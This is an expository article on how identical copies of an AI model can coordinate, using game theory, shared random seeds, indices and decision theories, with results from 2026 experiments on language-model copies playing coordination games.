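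In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies with identical prompts and no seed choose between always sharing, which gives each client 2, and always keeping, which gives each client 1, so they share. In the server game, always yielding gives 6 and always pushing gives 0, so they yield. The best symmetric correlated equilibrium of that game gives only 5.25, even with randomness.

Private randomness does not improve on these rules. If each copy shares with probability q, each client averages 2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)², or 1 + q. If each copy yields with probability q in the server game, the average is 6q² + 9q(1 − q), or 9q − 3q². Both expressions are highest when q is 1. A context seed that both copies read does not help either, because they would both yield at some seed values and both push at others, for an average between 0 and 6.

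Copies that choose this way would ignore even a device that satisfies every inequality. Suppose the device in the server game draws one of three equally likely pairs of recommendations and sends each copy its own word, "push" or "yield". Following the recommendation averages 5, while always yielding averages 6. A copy that takes the policy-level view would therefore yield after reading "push", although it knows that the other copy has read "yield" and that pushing would get its client 7.

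This way of choosing is natural for a developer, who writes one prompt for all the copies and can change them all by editing it. It is harder to defend the claim that each copy should reason this way after it starts running. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* describes an AI working with clones of itself on a scattered underwater construction project, where radio works badly. The clones divide up the work by asking which policy would have been best for all of them at the outset, so they don't have to swim back to a meeting place. Copies with different clients have more reason to depart from the policy than these clones, who all want the same thing.

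The formal theory still relies on the disputed premise about judging actions, because M contains it. McAllister notes that Dai does not explain exactly how M works. If M treats a new rule as changing the output of both copies, the agent shares its results, but if M treats copy 2 as a separate program whose output stays the same, the agent keeps them to itself. Functional decision theory is a close relative of Dai's theory, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes in a discussion of it that someone has to specify how to calculate such probabilities. The agent must suppose that a fixed computation gives a result it does not actually give, and ordinary probability theory has no rule for such an impossible supposition.

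Finding the best rule can also take a great deal of computation. With two actions and ten possible seed values, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules to compare. An input of ten yes-or-no observations can take 1,024 forms, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* reports that the time for a naive search grows double-exponentially with the length of the input. Copies could follow this view only approximately, for example by comparing a few simple rules.

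### An action as evidence about the other copy

A copy could also cooperate because its choice is evidence about what the other copy chooses. Meulemans and colleagues describe evidential decision theory as choosing the action that one would most like to learn one had taken. If a copy learned that it had shared its results, it could infer that the other copy had shared too and that its client would get 2, but if it learned that it had kept them, it could infer that its client would get 1.

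Spohn's dependency equilibrium turns this into a condition on a joint distribution of actions. Let p(k | j) be the probability that player 2 takes action k given that player 1 takes action j. For every action j that player 1 takes with positive probability, and every alternative q,

Σₖ p(k | j) × u(j, k) ≥ Σₖ p(k | q) × u(q, k),

and the same holds for player 2. In a correlated equilibrium both sides use p(k | j), because the other player's behaviour stays as it was when the first player disobeys. Here the right-hand side uses p(k | q), so a change of action brings a change in what the player expects of the other.

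For example, suppose both copies share with probability 3/8, both keep with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. When copy 1 shares, copy 2 also shares with probability 3/4, so copy 1's client averages 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. When copy 1 keeps, copy 2 shares with probability 1/4, so the client averages 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.5. The two averages are equal, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn finds a family of these equilibria in which each player shares with probability x and averages 1 + x. When x = 1, both always share, and no other dependency equilibrium of the game gives either player more.

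If a player never takes some action, the probability of the other player's choice, conditional on that action, is undefined. Spohn deals with this by considering distributions in which every combination of actions has positive probability, then letting the probabilities of the unwanted ones shrink to zero. Suppose both copies almost always share, both keep with probability ε, and each mismatch has probability ε². When ε is small, a copy that keeps can be nearly certain that the other keeps too, so it expects about 1, compared with about 2 if it shares. As ε goes to zero, the distribution approaches one in which both copies always share, so Spohn counts mutual sharing as an equilibrium.

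The choice of shrinking probabilities matters. If the rare defections were independent, a copy that kept its results would expect the other to share, which would give its client 3. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. Identical copies that always share have zero probability of keeping, so what they should infer from a hypothetical defection depends on what would have caused it. A rounding error on one server would be weak evidence about the other copy, while a flaw in the shared weights would be strong evidence. Mathematicians have also disagreed about how to define these cases. *Dependency equilibria* (2024), which shares its title with Spohn's article, proposes two alternative definitions, and *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that one stricter definition excludes some Nash equilibria.

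For Chicken with the same payoffs as the server game, Spohn finds that the highest equal payoff in a dependency equilibrium is 6. He proves more generally that any single combination of actions is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Both yielding meets this condition because it gives each player 6, more than the 14/3 each gets in the Nash equilibrium where they mix independently.

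| Average payoff to each client | Prisoner's Dilemma | Server game |
|---|---|---|
| Best symmetric correlated equilibrium | 1 | 5.25 |
| Best common rule, no seed | 2 | 6 |
| Best symmetric dependency equilibrium | 2 | 6 |

The condition permits some very bad outcomes too. In the meeting game, suppose copy 1 proposes the morning and copy 2 the afternoon two-thirds of the time, and they swap otherwise. They never agree, so both clients always get 0. Each copy expects 0 whichever time it proposes, so this is a dependency equilibrium. The fair public coin, which gives each client 1.5, is not a dependency equilibrium if the distribution records only the copies' actions, because copy 1 expects more when it proposes the morning than when it proposes the afternoon. It becomes one if each copy also takes into account the coin flip it has seen, since agreeing on either time is a Nash equilibrium.

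Spohn takes seriously the objection that dependency equilibria are "causal nonsense" because Ann's choice depends on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's, which seems to form a causal loop. He replies that the two choices can have a common cause, something earlier that produced both players' decision situations. For copies of a model, the common cause consists of the weights, the prompt and the seed. Spohn adds that players remain free to break the dependence, in which case they defect. Critics who accept the causal defence of defection will reply that a copy able to break the dependence should do so.

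Meulemans and colleagues extend Spohn's idea to agents that learn. Their agents predict their own actions along with everyone else's, and the paper lists several AIs built from one base model as a source of the similarity that makes such predictions informative. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents converge to a form of equilibrium based on beliefs that link their own actions to others', if the agents' initial hypotheses include the true description of the world. The result applies to idealized Bayesian agents and does not show that current language models reason this way.

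### The dispute over a shared random input

Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also treats copies as choosing together. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* tells an agent to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and that output includes the choices of every other running instance. Commenters in a 2010 online discussion tried to work out what such agents would do in Chicken.

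One commenter described a game with payoffs of 0 each if both players yield, 1 for pushing alone, −1 for yielding alone and −10 each if both push. Two agents that know they use the same decision procedure face a choice between 0 and −10, so they yield. Another commenter asked whether a correlated equilibrium would do better. It would not in this game, because the two players' payoffs never add up to more than 0. A correlated equilibrium can do better with some other payoffs, and the first commenter expected the agents to find it if they had a source of randomness.

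One objection was that agents who always act alike in a symmetric game cannot take different roles, even if doing so would be better. A single random number would not help, because both agents would respond to it in the same way, whatever its source. On this view, each agent needs its own independent randomness. The reply was that a correlated equilibrium uses a pair of related random numbers, one for each player. Someone suggested the digits of pi as a public source, but the agents would need to settle on the same digit without communicating.

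Changing one payoff in the server game shows that each side was partly right. If each client gets 4 instead of 6 when both copies yield, and the other payoffs stay the same, the clients get 9 in total when one copy pushes and the other yields, compared with 8 when both yield.

| What the copies have | Best common rule | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| The same random number, no index | always yield | 4 |
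| Private randomness | yield with probability 0.9 | 4.05 |
| The same random number and an index | one pushes, the number decides which | 4.5 |
| Opposite private words, "push" and "yield" | obey the word | 4.5 |

A shared random number alone does not help here. Private randomness helps slightly because the copies sometimes end up in different roles, but they also crash the server 1% of the time. To reach 4.5, the copies need something that differs between them, such as an index. An index alone would give the same total of 9 but would favour the same client every time. Adding the shared number makes the outcome fair.

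For any payoffs of this kind, randomness can raise the average for copies that follow a common rule only if the two payoffs in an unequal outcome add up to more than the two payoffs when both yield. In the original server game these totals are 9 and 12, so a seed can't raise the average for such copies. With the usual ordering of payoffs in Chicken, the Nash equilibrium with independent mixing can't beat always yielding, though one commenter thought it could. In that equilibrium, a copy gets the same average from yielding as from pushing, and yielding never earns more than the payoff for both yielding.

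### When copies can come apart

Private draws weaken the evidential argument more than the policy-level one. Suppose two copies of one model have settled on sharing their results with probability 0.6, and each makes its own draw. Once a copy knows this probability, it can't learn anything about the other's draw from its own. Keeping then has a higher expected payoff (3 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.2) than sharing (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). A copy's choice is evidence about the other's only earlier, while it is still working out what probability to use and can expect the other copy to be reasoning in the same way. Under the policy-level argument, a copy follows a rule chosen in advance and does not reconsider after the draw.

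When the copies have different prompts, the dependence between their choices is a matter of degree. Let α be the probability that the other copy shares if this one does, and β the probability that it shares if this one keeps. Sharing averages 2α and keeping averages 1 + 2β, so sharing is better only if α exceeds β by more than 0.5. Yielding in the server game requires a much smaller gap. If α and β now refer to yielding, then yielding averages 2 + 4α and pushing averages 7β. If α is 0.9, yielding is better as long as β is below 0.8. Two copies with somewhat different prompts could therefore have good evidential reasons to yield in the server game but none to share in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

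*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends dependency equilibria to players of different types, who may be unsure which type they face. In one example, a player's choice is evidence about the other's only if their types match, which happens half the time. Each player produces 3 for itself and receives 3 from a player of the same type but nothing from a player of the other type, so it averages 3 + 3/2 = 4.5. A developer who runs several copies could likewise give a common seed to only some of them. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a concept for such cases that uses a graph to show which players' actions may depend on one another. The concept lies between Nash equilibrium, where players act independently, and dependency equilibrium, where all their actions may be linked.

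The evidential and policy-level views differ when one copy has extra information. Suppose one copy in the server game chooses first, and the second copy reads in a log that the first has yielded. On the standard view, the second copy should push, because it then gets 7 instead of 6. An evidential reasoner agrees, because it already knows the first copy's action and its own choice gives no further evidence about it. On the policy-level view, the second copy should follow the rule that would have been best before the copies knew which of them would go first. If both always yield, each averages 6. If the second copy pushes whenever the first yields, the first does better by pushing, the second then yields, and each copy averages (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 over the two roles. The second copy should therefore yield on this view, even though its client gets 6 when it could have had 7.

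Copies with different clients also lack an obvious common payoff to maximize. McAllister's formula has a single U, and *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* assumes that an agent's alternate selves all have the same utility function. If the two prompts are identical, neither copy can tell from its prompt which client it serves, and maximizing the average payoff is a reasonable substitute. Once the prompts name the clients, a rule can depend on the name. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, client A does best under the rule "A's copy keeps, B's copy shares", which gives A 3 and B 0, and client B does best under the reverse. The copies would have to decide how to weight the clients' payoffs before they could compare rules.

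Symmetry can settle that question when swapping the clients leaves the game unchanged, because neither client then has a claim to more weight. It can't do so when their payoffs are unequal. *Which decision theory should we use?* argues that probably no theory of individual choice would lead to Nash equilibrium play in every game, because many games have several equilibria and choosing between them requires facts from outside the game. A developer can supply such a fact by writing the chosen rule into both prompts, but a client who can edit its own copy's prompt can remove the rule.

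## Copies with one goal: choosing the same option and choosing different ones

Copies that all work toward one goal are in what economists call a common-payoff game, where every outcome gives all the players the same payoff. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) traces a fact about these games to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner: the best combination of strategies is always a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing its strategy, everyone would gain, so the combination would not have been the best. The copies therefore have no reason to depart from the best plan. Their difficulty is that each has to act without knowing what the others are doing.

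### Matching tasks

Suppose n copies each choose among m equally good options and succeed only if they all choose the same one. If each copy chooses independently and uniformly at random, the first copy can choose anything, and each of the other n − 1 copies matches it with probability 1/m, so they all agree with probability (1/m)ⁿ⁻¹.

| | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
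| 10 options | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A common seed raises every figure in the table to 1. With a context seed, the copies must also number the options the same way, since "take option 3" picks different file names from lists in different orders. Sorting the lists alphabetically prevents this.

A common seed makes the copies agree, but not necessarily on a good option. Suppose two copies must use the same file format. They score 1 point if both use format A, 0.5 if both use format B, and 0 if they differ. Each copy picks A with probability 0.9. With separate draws, they average 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.815. With a common sampler seed, they never differ and average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If both are prompted to use A, they score 1 every time.

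### The averaging argument

The file-format example is a case of a general result. A seeded plan specifies what each copy does for every value of the seed and for everything the copy might observe. Let p(s) be the probability that the seed is s, and V(s) the plan's average payoff when it is. The plan is worth

Σₛ p(s) × V(s).

The seeded plan's value is the average of V(s) over the seeds, so at least one seed value s* has a V(s*) at least that high. The developer can stop drawing seeds and tell every copy to act as if the seed were s*. For example, if four equally likely seeds give payoffs of 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the seeded plan is worth 0.8, and always using the second seed gives 0.9.

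The argument covers private randomness too. The developer can imagine making all the copies' private draws in advance and listing them in one long seed. Some value of that seed does at least as well as the average, and each copy needs to know only its own part. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019) describes this geometrically. The plans that use common and private randomness form a set, like a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the plans without randomness. The payoff is linear on this set, so it reaches its highest value at a corner.

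*The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022) proves the same result for teams whose members observe different things, as copies with separate contexts do. The CHSH game from physics illustrates this. Two copies each receive a document containing a 0 or a 1, and the four combinations are equally likely. Each copy answers A or B without seeing the other's document. To succeed, they must give different answers if both documents contain a 1 and the same answer otherwise.

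If both copies always answer A, they succeed in three cases out of four. No plan without randomness does better. To succeed whenever at least one document contains a 0, copy 1's answer to a 0 must match copy 2's answers to both 0 and 1, and copy 1's answer to a 1 must match copy 2's answer to a 0. All four answers are then the same, so the copies fail when both documents contain a 1. By the averaging argument, a shared seed cannot raise the success rate above 3/4 either. The theorem is limited to ordinary random numbers because players who share entangled quantum particles, which copies of a language model do not have, can succeed about 85% of the time.

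The argument has several conditions:

- Someone has to be able to choose the plan beforehand. A developer can't write "use format A" into the prompts without foreseeing that the copies will need a common format. A sampler seed shared by copies with the same prompt covers choices that nobody listed.
- Each copy has to know its part. The best plan may give copy 1 and copy 2 different jobs, and copies with identical prompts can't tell which job is theirs.
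- The seed must carry no information about the task. If it does, it can help for the same reason that any other clue helps. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) compares a source that is related to the environment to a consultant or a mole, depending on what it reveals.
- The developer must care about the average payoff over situations whose probabilities are known, and nobody may be choosing the situation to make the copies fail. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) describes a contest with an opponent that two teammates win with probability 1 if they share a random source, while separate draws between the same two moves risk a combination that loses.

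The argument shows that a good fixed seed exists but doesn't identify it. A developer could test many seeds on sample tasks and keep the best one, but with few samples that seed may have done best by chance. Writing a sensible rule is usually easier.

### Noisy estimates near a tie

A fixed rule can fail badly when the copies have slightly different information about which option is better. Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2018) studied this problem in *Buridan's ass in coordination games* on the Alignment Forum. The title refers to an old philosophical example in which a donkey starves because it can't decide between two equally good piles of hay.

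Two copies each choose X or Y. If both choose X, they get 1 point each. If both choose Y, they get u points each, where u is between 0 and 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. They can agree on a plan before they learn anything about u but can't communicate afterwards. If both knew u exactly, they could choose Y whenever u is at least 1 and X otherwise, and each would always get the larger of 1 and u.

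Now suppose each copy has only an estimate of u, which is wrong by up to ε in either direction, and the two errors are independent. This might happen if the copies have read different parts of a project's files. If u is exactly 1, each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below 1, so the copies choose differently half the time and average 0.5 points instead of 1. More accurate estimates don't help, because each is equally likely to fall on either side of 1 however small ε is. Any other threshold has the same problem. With a threshold of 1.2, the copies average (1 + 1.2)/4 = 0.55 when u is 1.2, although both choosing Y would give them 1.2.

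No other rule avoids the problem if the copies' random draws are separate. For every such pair of rules, there is some u at which the copies get at least half a point less than the larger of 1 and u. The proof looks at copy 1's probability of choosing Y, which it calls τ(u):

1. If τ(0) is at least 0.5, consider u = 0. Choosing Y earns nothing there, so the copies average at most 0.5, when they could have had 1.
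2. If τ(2) is at most 0.5, consider u = 2. Copy 1 chooses X at least half the time, which earns at most 1 point, so the copies average at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, when they could have had 2.
3. Otherwise τ starts below 0.5 and ends above it. A small change in u only slightly changes the estimates that copy 1 is likely to see, so τ has no jumps and must equal 0.5 at some u in between. At that u copy 1 is in effect tossing a fair coin. Whatever copy 2 does, it matches the coin half the time, so the copies lose at least half of what they could have had, which is at least half a point.

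The proof requires only that the probability of choosing Y has no jumps as u changes. It therefore also applies to copies that know u exactly, if that probability rises gradually with u and each copy samples independently.

A shared random number removes most of the loss. In jessicata's solution, the copies use it to draw a common threshold uniformly between 1 − √ε and 1 + √ε, and each chooses Y if its own estimate is above the threshold. If ε is 0.01, the threshold lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The copies choose differently only if the threshold falls between their two estimates, which are at most 0.02 apart, so the probability of this is at most 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. When u is exactly 1, the estimates are on average 0.0067 apart, so the copies choose differently one time in thirty and average 0.967 points instead of 0.5.

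The copies lose at most 2√ε + ε points on average, whatever u is. There are two sources of loss. The copies differ with probability at most √ε, and that costs them at most 1 + √ε + ε. When they agree, they may agree on the worse option, but only if u is within √ε + ε of 1, so that mistake costs no more than √ε + ε. Weighting each cost by its probability gives

√ε × (1 + √ε + ε) + (1 − √ε) × (√ε + ε) = 2√ε + ε.

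The limit is 0.21 when ε = 0.01 and about 0.02 when ε = 0.0001. The proof in the original post is slightly different and assumes that every agreement is worth at least 1 point. That is not quite true, since the copies earn only 0.95 if both choose Y when u is 0.95, but the stated limit is correct. A wider range makes the threshold less likely to fall between the estimates, but it lets the copies agree more often on the worse option.

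The appendix to *Buridan's ass in coordination games* extends the method to any number of copies and options. Each copy gives every combination of actions a probability that rises with that combination's estimated payoff. It then uses the shared random number to pick one combination, the way sampling software picks a token, and takes its own action from that combination. The expected loss goes to zero as the errors in the estimates go to zero.

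This result is consistent with the averaging argument because it concerns the worst value of u. Suppose instead that u is known to be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, with ε still 0.01. The copies can then disagree only if u falls within 0.01 of the threshold, which happens 1% of the time, and they disagree in a third of those cases. This holds for any fixed threshold well inside the range, and therefore for the random threshold too. But the copies agree on the worse option more often with the random threshold than with a fixed threshold of 1, so they lose about 0.0042 points on average instead of about 0.0033.

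Commenters on the post argued about how much this matters. gjm said the benefit comes from the copies sharing a secret number that a hypothetical adversary choosing u can't see. Another commenter suggested agreeing on a random number of 0.5 in advance, which would fix the threshold at 1. The reply was that some values of u would then give a bad result on average, whereas a number drawn after u is settled gives a good average result for every u. Paul Christiano added that a literal adversary isn't necessary. A designer who wants to show that a method works seldom knows the true probabilities of the situations it will meet, and randomness allows a guarantee without them. Wei Dai thought that even someone who reasons from a prior should sometimes randomize, because the environment might contain something that searches for the inputs on which a procedure does worst.

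A developer's choice depends on how often the same nearly tied decision recurs. If the copies face thousands of different decisions with well-spread payoffs, a fixed threshold does almost no harm. If they face one nearly tied decision again and again, a fixed threshold could fail half the time, and a new common number for each attempt would prevent that. If the copies can communicate, having one estimate u and tell the others is simpler still.

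### Why a common seed cannot split a task

Copies that apply the same rule g to the same prompt x and the same seed s all choose g(x, s). This is true whatever s is, so they never split a task. A more complicated rule can't help, because it is still one rule applied to the same inputs.

Adding private randomness helps the copies choose different tasks, but the common seed then does nothing to raise their best chance of covering every task. For any value of the common seed, the copies' choices are independent draws from the same distribution. With two copies and two tasks, if each copy takes the first task with probability p, they choose different tasks with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. With n copies and n tasks, they cover every task with probability n! × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where pᵢ is the probability that a copy chooses task i. Numbers that add up to 1 have their largest product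 when they are equal, so this probability is at most n!/nⁿ. Since this limit applies at every seed value, it also applies to the average over seeds.

Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026) prove a more general version of this limit in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, which studies identical users who must take distinct roles. They mention copies of one AI model started from the same prompt as an example of such users.

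| Copies and tasks | Chance that independent even draws cover every task | Average number of tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 6.51 |

The last column matters when partial success has some value. If five copies look for faults in five modules and each picks its module independently at random, they will almost never cover all five, but they will cover more than three on average. With a shared seed and no index, they all pick the same module, so they cover only one.

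### A seed and an index

Zhang and colleagues describe how labelled users can take different tasks by combining their index with common randomness. The common random number selects one of the equally likely orderings of the tasks, and user j takes the task in position j. For example, if five copies get the order 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 from the seed, then copy 1 takes task 4, copy 2 takes task 1, and so on. No two copies take the same task, because each task appears once in the list. Before the seed is drawn, each copy is equally likely to get any of the five tasks.

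A model that shuffles a list of five tasks itself may make a mistake. A simpler rule is for each copy to add its index to a common random number from 1 to 5, and to subtract 5 if the total is above 5. With a common number of 3, copies 1 to 5 take tasks 4, 5, 1, 2 and 3. Only five of the 120 possible orderings can occur, but each copy is still equally likely to get each task. Samplers can use the same idea by shifting one common random number by a different fraction for each copy, which spreads the copies' draws evenly.

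Each copy must also know how many copies there are, and it can't use a random session number as its index. If five copies each choose one of five tasks by dividing their session number by 5 and taking the remainder, the remainders collide as often as independent random choices would, and the copies cover all five tasks only 3.8% of the time.

Copies that can communicate a little can create an index for themselves. In one method Zhang and colleagues analyse, each user draws a long random name and announces it, and the users number themselves in order, starting from the lowest name. The names must come from private randomness, because a common seed would give every user the same name. If five copies each draw a number from 1 to 1,000,000, the probability that two of them match is about 10 in a million, since there are ten pairs of copies.

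In another method, called musical chairs, each copy picks a role at random, keeps it if no other copy has picked it, and draws again otherwise. With two copies, two roles and reliable detection of clashes, the probability that the copies still clash after ten rounds is 1/1,024. Copies could detect clashes by recording the tasks they have claimed in a shared folder. The method can't work if they have no way to detect them.

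The users don't need to exchange any information, however. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a device that sends one of two users a 0 and the other a 1, at random and regardless of what they do. These numbers settle the users' roles at once. A developer's program does the same thing when it puts the word "first" in one copy's prompt and "second" in the other's.

### One volunteer among twenty

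Sometimes exactly one copy needs to act, for example to restart a server or reply to a customer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a well-known problem of this form, the Platonia dilemma, in a 1983 magazine column reprinted in his essay collection *Metamagical Themas* (1985). An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, each of whom may send a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one of them does, the sender receives a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. The thinkers don't know who the others are, and the offer lapses if anyone tries to find out.

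Hofstadter assumes that the thinkers all reason alike and therefore all reach the same conclusion. If they all decide to send, nobody wins, and if they all decide not to, nobody wins either. They can do better by each sending with some probability p. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is

20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹,

which is highest when p = 1/20. It is then 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.377. As the number of participants grows, the chance falls toward 1/e, about 0.368, if each participant uses one over that number as the probability.

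| What the participants have | Chance of exactly one telegram | Each participant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| The same rule, no randomness | 0 | 0 |
| One common seed, no index | 0 | 0 |
| Private randomness, p = 1/20 | 0.377 | 0.019 |
| An index only | 1 | 1 for participant 1, 0 for the rest |
| One common seed and an index | 1 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the seed is a random number from 1 to 20, and the participant with that number sends the telegram. In the original problem, the participants have no numbers because their letters are identical and they can't contact each other. Copies of a model face the same restriction only if their developer doesn't number them.

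The winner of the dilemma keeps the money and must agree never to share it, so this isn't quite a common-payoff game. A participant whose die tells it not to send is tempted to send anyway, because it can't win if it obeys, but if it sends, it wins whenever the other nineteen all hold back, which has probability 0.377. Hofstadter answers that someone who would ignore the die never really decided to follow it, and imagines a button that rolls the die and sends the telegram if the die says to, without letting the person interfere.

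Copies that share a goal don't have this temptation to ignore their draws. Suppose twenty copies want exactly one of them to restart a server, and each independently volunteers with probability 1/20. If a copy that drew "hold back" volunteers anyway, the team succeeds when none of the other nineteen volunteer, which has probability 0.95¹⁹. If it holds back, the team succeeds when exactly one of the others volunteers, which has probability 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸. Since 19 × 0.05 is 0.95, this is also 0.95¹⁹, so the copy can't improve the team's chances by ignoring its draw.

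### Two numbered copies

*Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* describes the problem that led Wei Dai to revise his decision theory. Two copies of an agent run at the same time. One receives the input "1" and the other receives "2", and each must output A or B. If their outputs differ, each copy gets $10. Otherwise, they get nothing.

Under Dai's original method, the copy with input 1 evaluates what would happen if it output A. The other copy runs the same algorithm but on a different input, so the first copy can't infer whether the other will output the same letter or the opposite one. Some people who discussed the problem thought that the original method could still succeed if the copy's estimates already linked "A on input 1" with "B on input 2". That would give the right answer, but it assumes that the estimates already settle which copy takes which letter,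 which is what the copies need to work out.

The revised method compares four whole rules.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two of the four rules are equally good, and the copies must settle on the same one. Both copies do the same calculation, since it doesn't depend on the input. If their shared program breaks ties in a fixed way, for example by taking the first rule in the list, both choose the rule "A on input 1, B on input 2" and succeed. If each copy broke the tie with its own coin, they would succeed only half the time.

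Because each copy has an index, the copies can split up by all choosing the same rule, which makes the splitting task a matching task. The averaging argument therefore applies, and a common seed can't raise their chance of success above what the fixed tie-break gives. The seed can still make the division fair, or unpredictable to an outsider who knows the rule but not the seed.

Fairness seldom matters between copies that share a goal, but rotating their roles can keep one copy's errors from always affecting the same task. Suppose two copies check two modules, and copy 1's prompt contains a misleading document that makes it miss some faults. If copy 1 always checks module A, that module gets a poor check every time. If a seed assigns the modules at random, each gets the poor check about half the time. The average number of missed faults per run may be the same, but over several runs the developer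 has a better chance of finding them all.

### The best rule that identical copies can share

Copies without an index may all have to follow the same rule, using private randomness if necessary. Emmons and colleagues prove that when copies share a goal, the best such rule is always a Nash equilibrium.

In one example, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of people, one going home and one going to work. If the taxis go to different places, both groups get a ride and the payoff is 2. If they go to the same place, only one group does and the payoff is 1. The best rule for identical taxis is for each to toss its own fair coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. If one taxi goes to the office every time while the other still tosses its coin, they split up half the time and the average is still 1.5.

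The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the copies follow the best common rule, but one of them could raise the payoff by taking some action more often. Now let every copy shift a little probability to that action. Usually no copy's choice changes, occasionally one does, and far more rarely several do. If two copies each have an independent 1% chance of changing their action, exactly one changes 1.98% of the time and both change 0.01% of the time. As the shift gets smaller, the cases in which several copies change become negligible compared with those in which only one does. By assumption, a change by one copy raises the payoff on average, so a small enough shift produces a better rule than the best common rule, which is impossible.

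The argument uses only small changes to the rule, so it also holds for rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no slightly different common rule is better. Training usually finds local optima, so if a developer has trained one strategy for all the copies until it stops improving, retraining a single copy can't improve the team's result. Improving it further requires changing at least two copies together.

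For copies with one goal, the result removes much of the disagreement about whether identical copies should apply the no-deviation condition. The best common rule is the one a developer would choose for all the copies at once, and it also passes the test that treats each copy as a separate player. However, some poor rules pass the test too. In another version of the taxi game, each group is so large that it needs both taxis, so the taxis must choose the same group. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst common rule.

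The best common rule may also have every copy choose the same option. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose a, b or c. If all choose a, the payoff is 1. If exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, it is slightly more than 1, and any other combination gives 0. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they would get the higher payoff only 0.9⁹ of the time, or about 39%. Identical robots should therefore all choose a. Numbering the robots would let them reach the higher payoff, but the gain might not be worth the effort.

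When the best common rule involves randomness, a small difference between copies can lead to a much better result. If one taxi goes to the office with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, the other does best by always going home. If it does, the first taxi does best by always going to the office, and the payoff rises to 2. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain special cases where players are indifferent, a locally optimal common rule can withstand small joint changes of this kind only if it involves no randomness. They regard this instability as a risk, since copies that come to differ by accident may fail to coordinate. A developer who can give each copy an index can use it to make the copies differ in a planned way.

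To see how often the best common rule is random, they generated games with two to five players and two to five actions each, and searched for it in 100 games of each size. When the payoffs were drawn at random, the best rule they found involved randomness in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. When the highest payoffs always came from matching, the best rule they found never involved randomness. Their search could miss the true best rule, because finding it is computationally hard, and games with random payoffs may not resemble the tasks that developers give to copies of a model.

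## How identical agents behave without a common seed

Several experiments from 2026 measure how well copies of a language model coordinate without a common seed, which provides a baseline for judging whether a seed helps. The copies often make the same choice because they favour the same options, and for the same reason they often fail to divide a task among themselves.

### Scores relative to Nash equilibrium

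Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models in games that the copies play once, with no communication and independent seeds. Two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers. The other eleven are open-weight, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. In the two-player games, each copy sees the payoff table, is told that the other player runs the same model, and tries to maximize its own reward. It answers with a probability for each action. The experimenters rotate the action labels between runs so that a model that tends to pick the first option doesn't appear to be coordinating.

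The score compares the copies' total payoff, a, with three reference points: N, the total in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium; O, the highest total in the table; and W, the lowest.

score = (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if a is below N.

A score of 0 corresponds to Nash play, 1 to the best joint outcome and −1 to the worst. The Nash baseline, N, can be low. For example, when two copies get 1 point each for matching, both choosing A is a symmetric equilibrium worth 2 points in total, but a score of 0 corresponds to the coin-tossing equilibrium, which is worth 1.

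The two hosted models almost always beat Nash play. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. The other models' results depended more on the type of game than on model size or the number of actions.

| Type of game | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (joint cooperation pays most but is risky) | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
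| Public goods (contributing helps both players but costs the contributor) | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for the same two |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.47 to 0.60 | mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Chicken | 0.86 to 1.00 | mostly near 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.47 to 0.60 | mixed, with one model at −0.88 |
| Splitting | 0.86 to 1.00 | below −0.5 for several |

A score below −0.5 in a splitting game is very poor. In the simplest version, two copies choose between two options, and each gains 1 point if they differ and loses 1 point if they match. An average score of −0.5 then means that they differ only a quarter of the time, which happens if both favour the same option and each picks it with probability of about 0.85.

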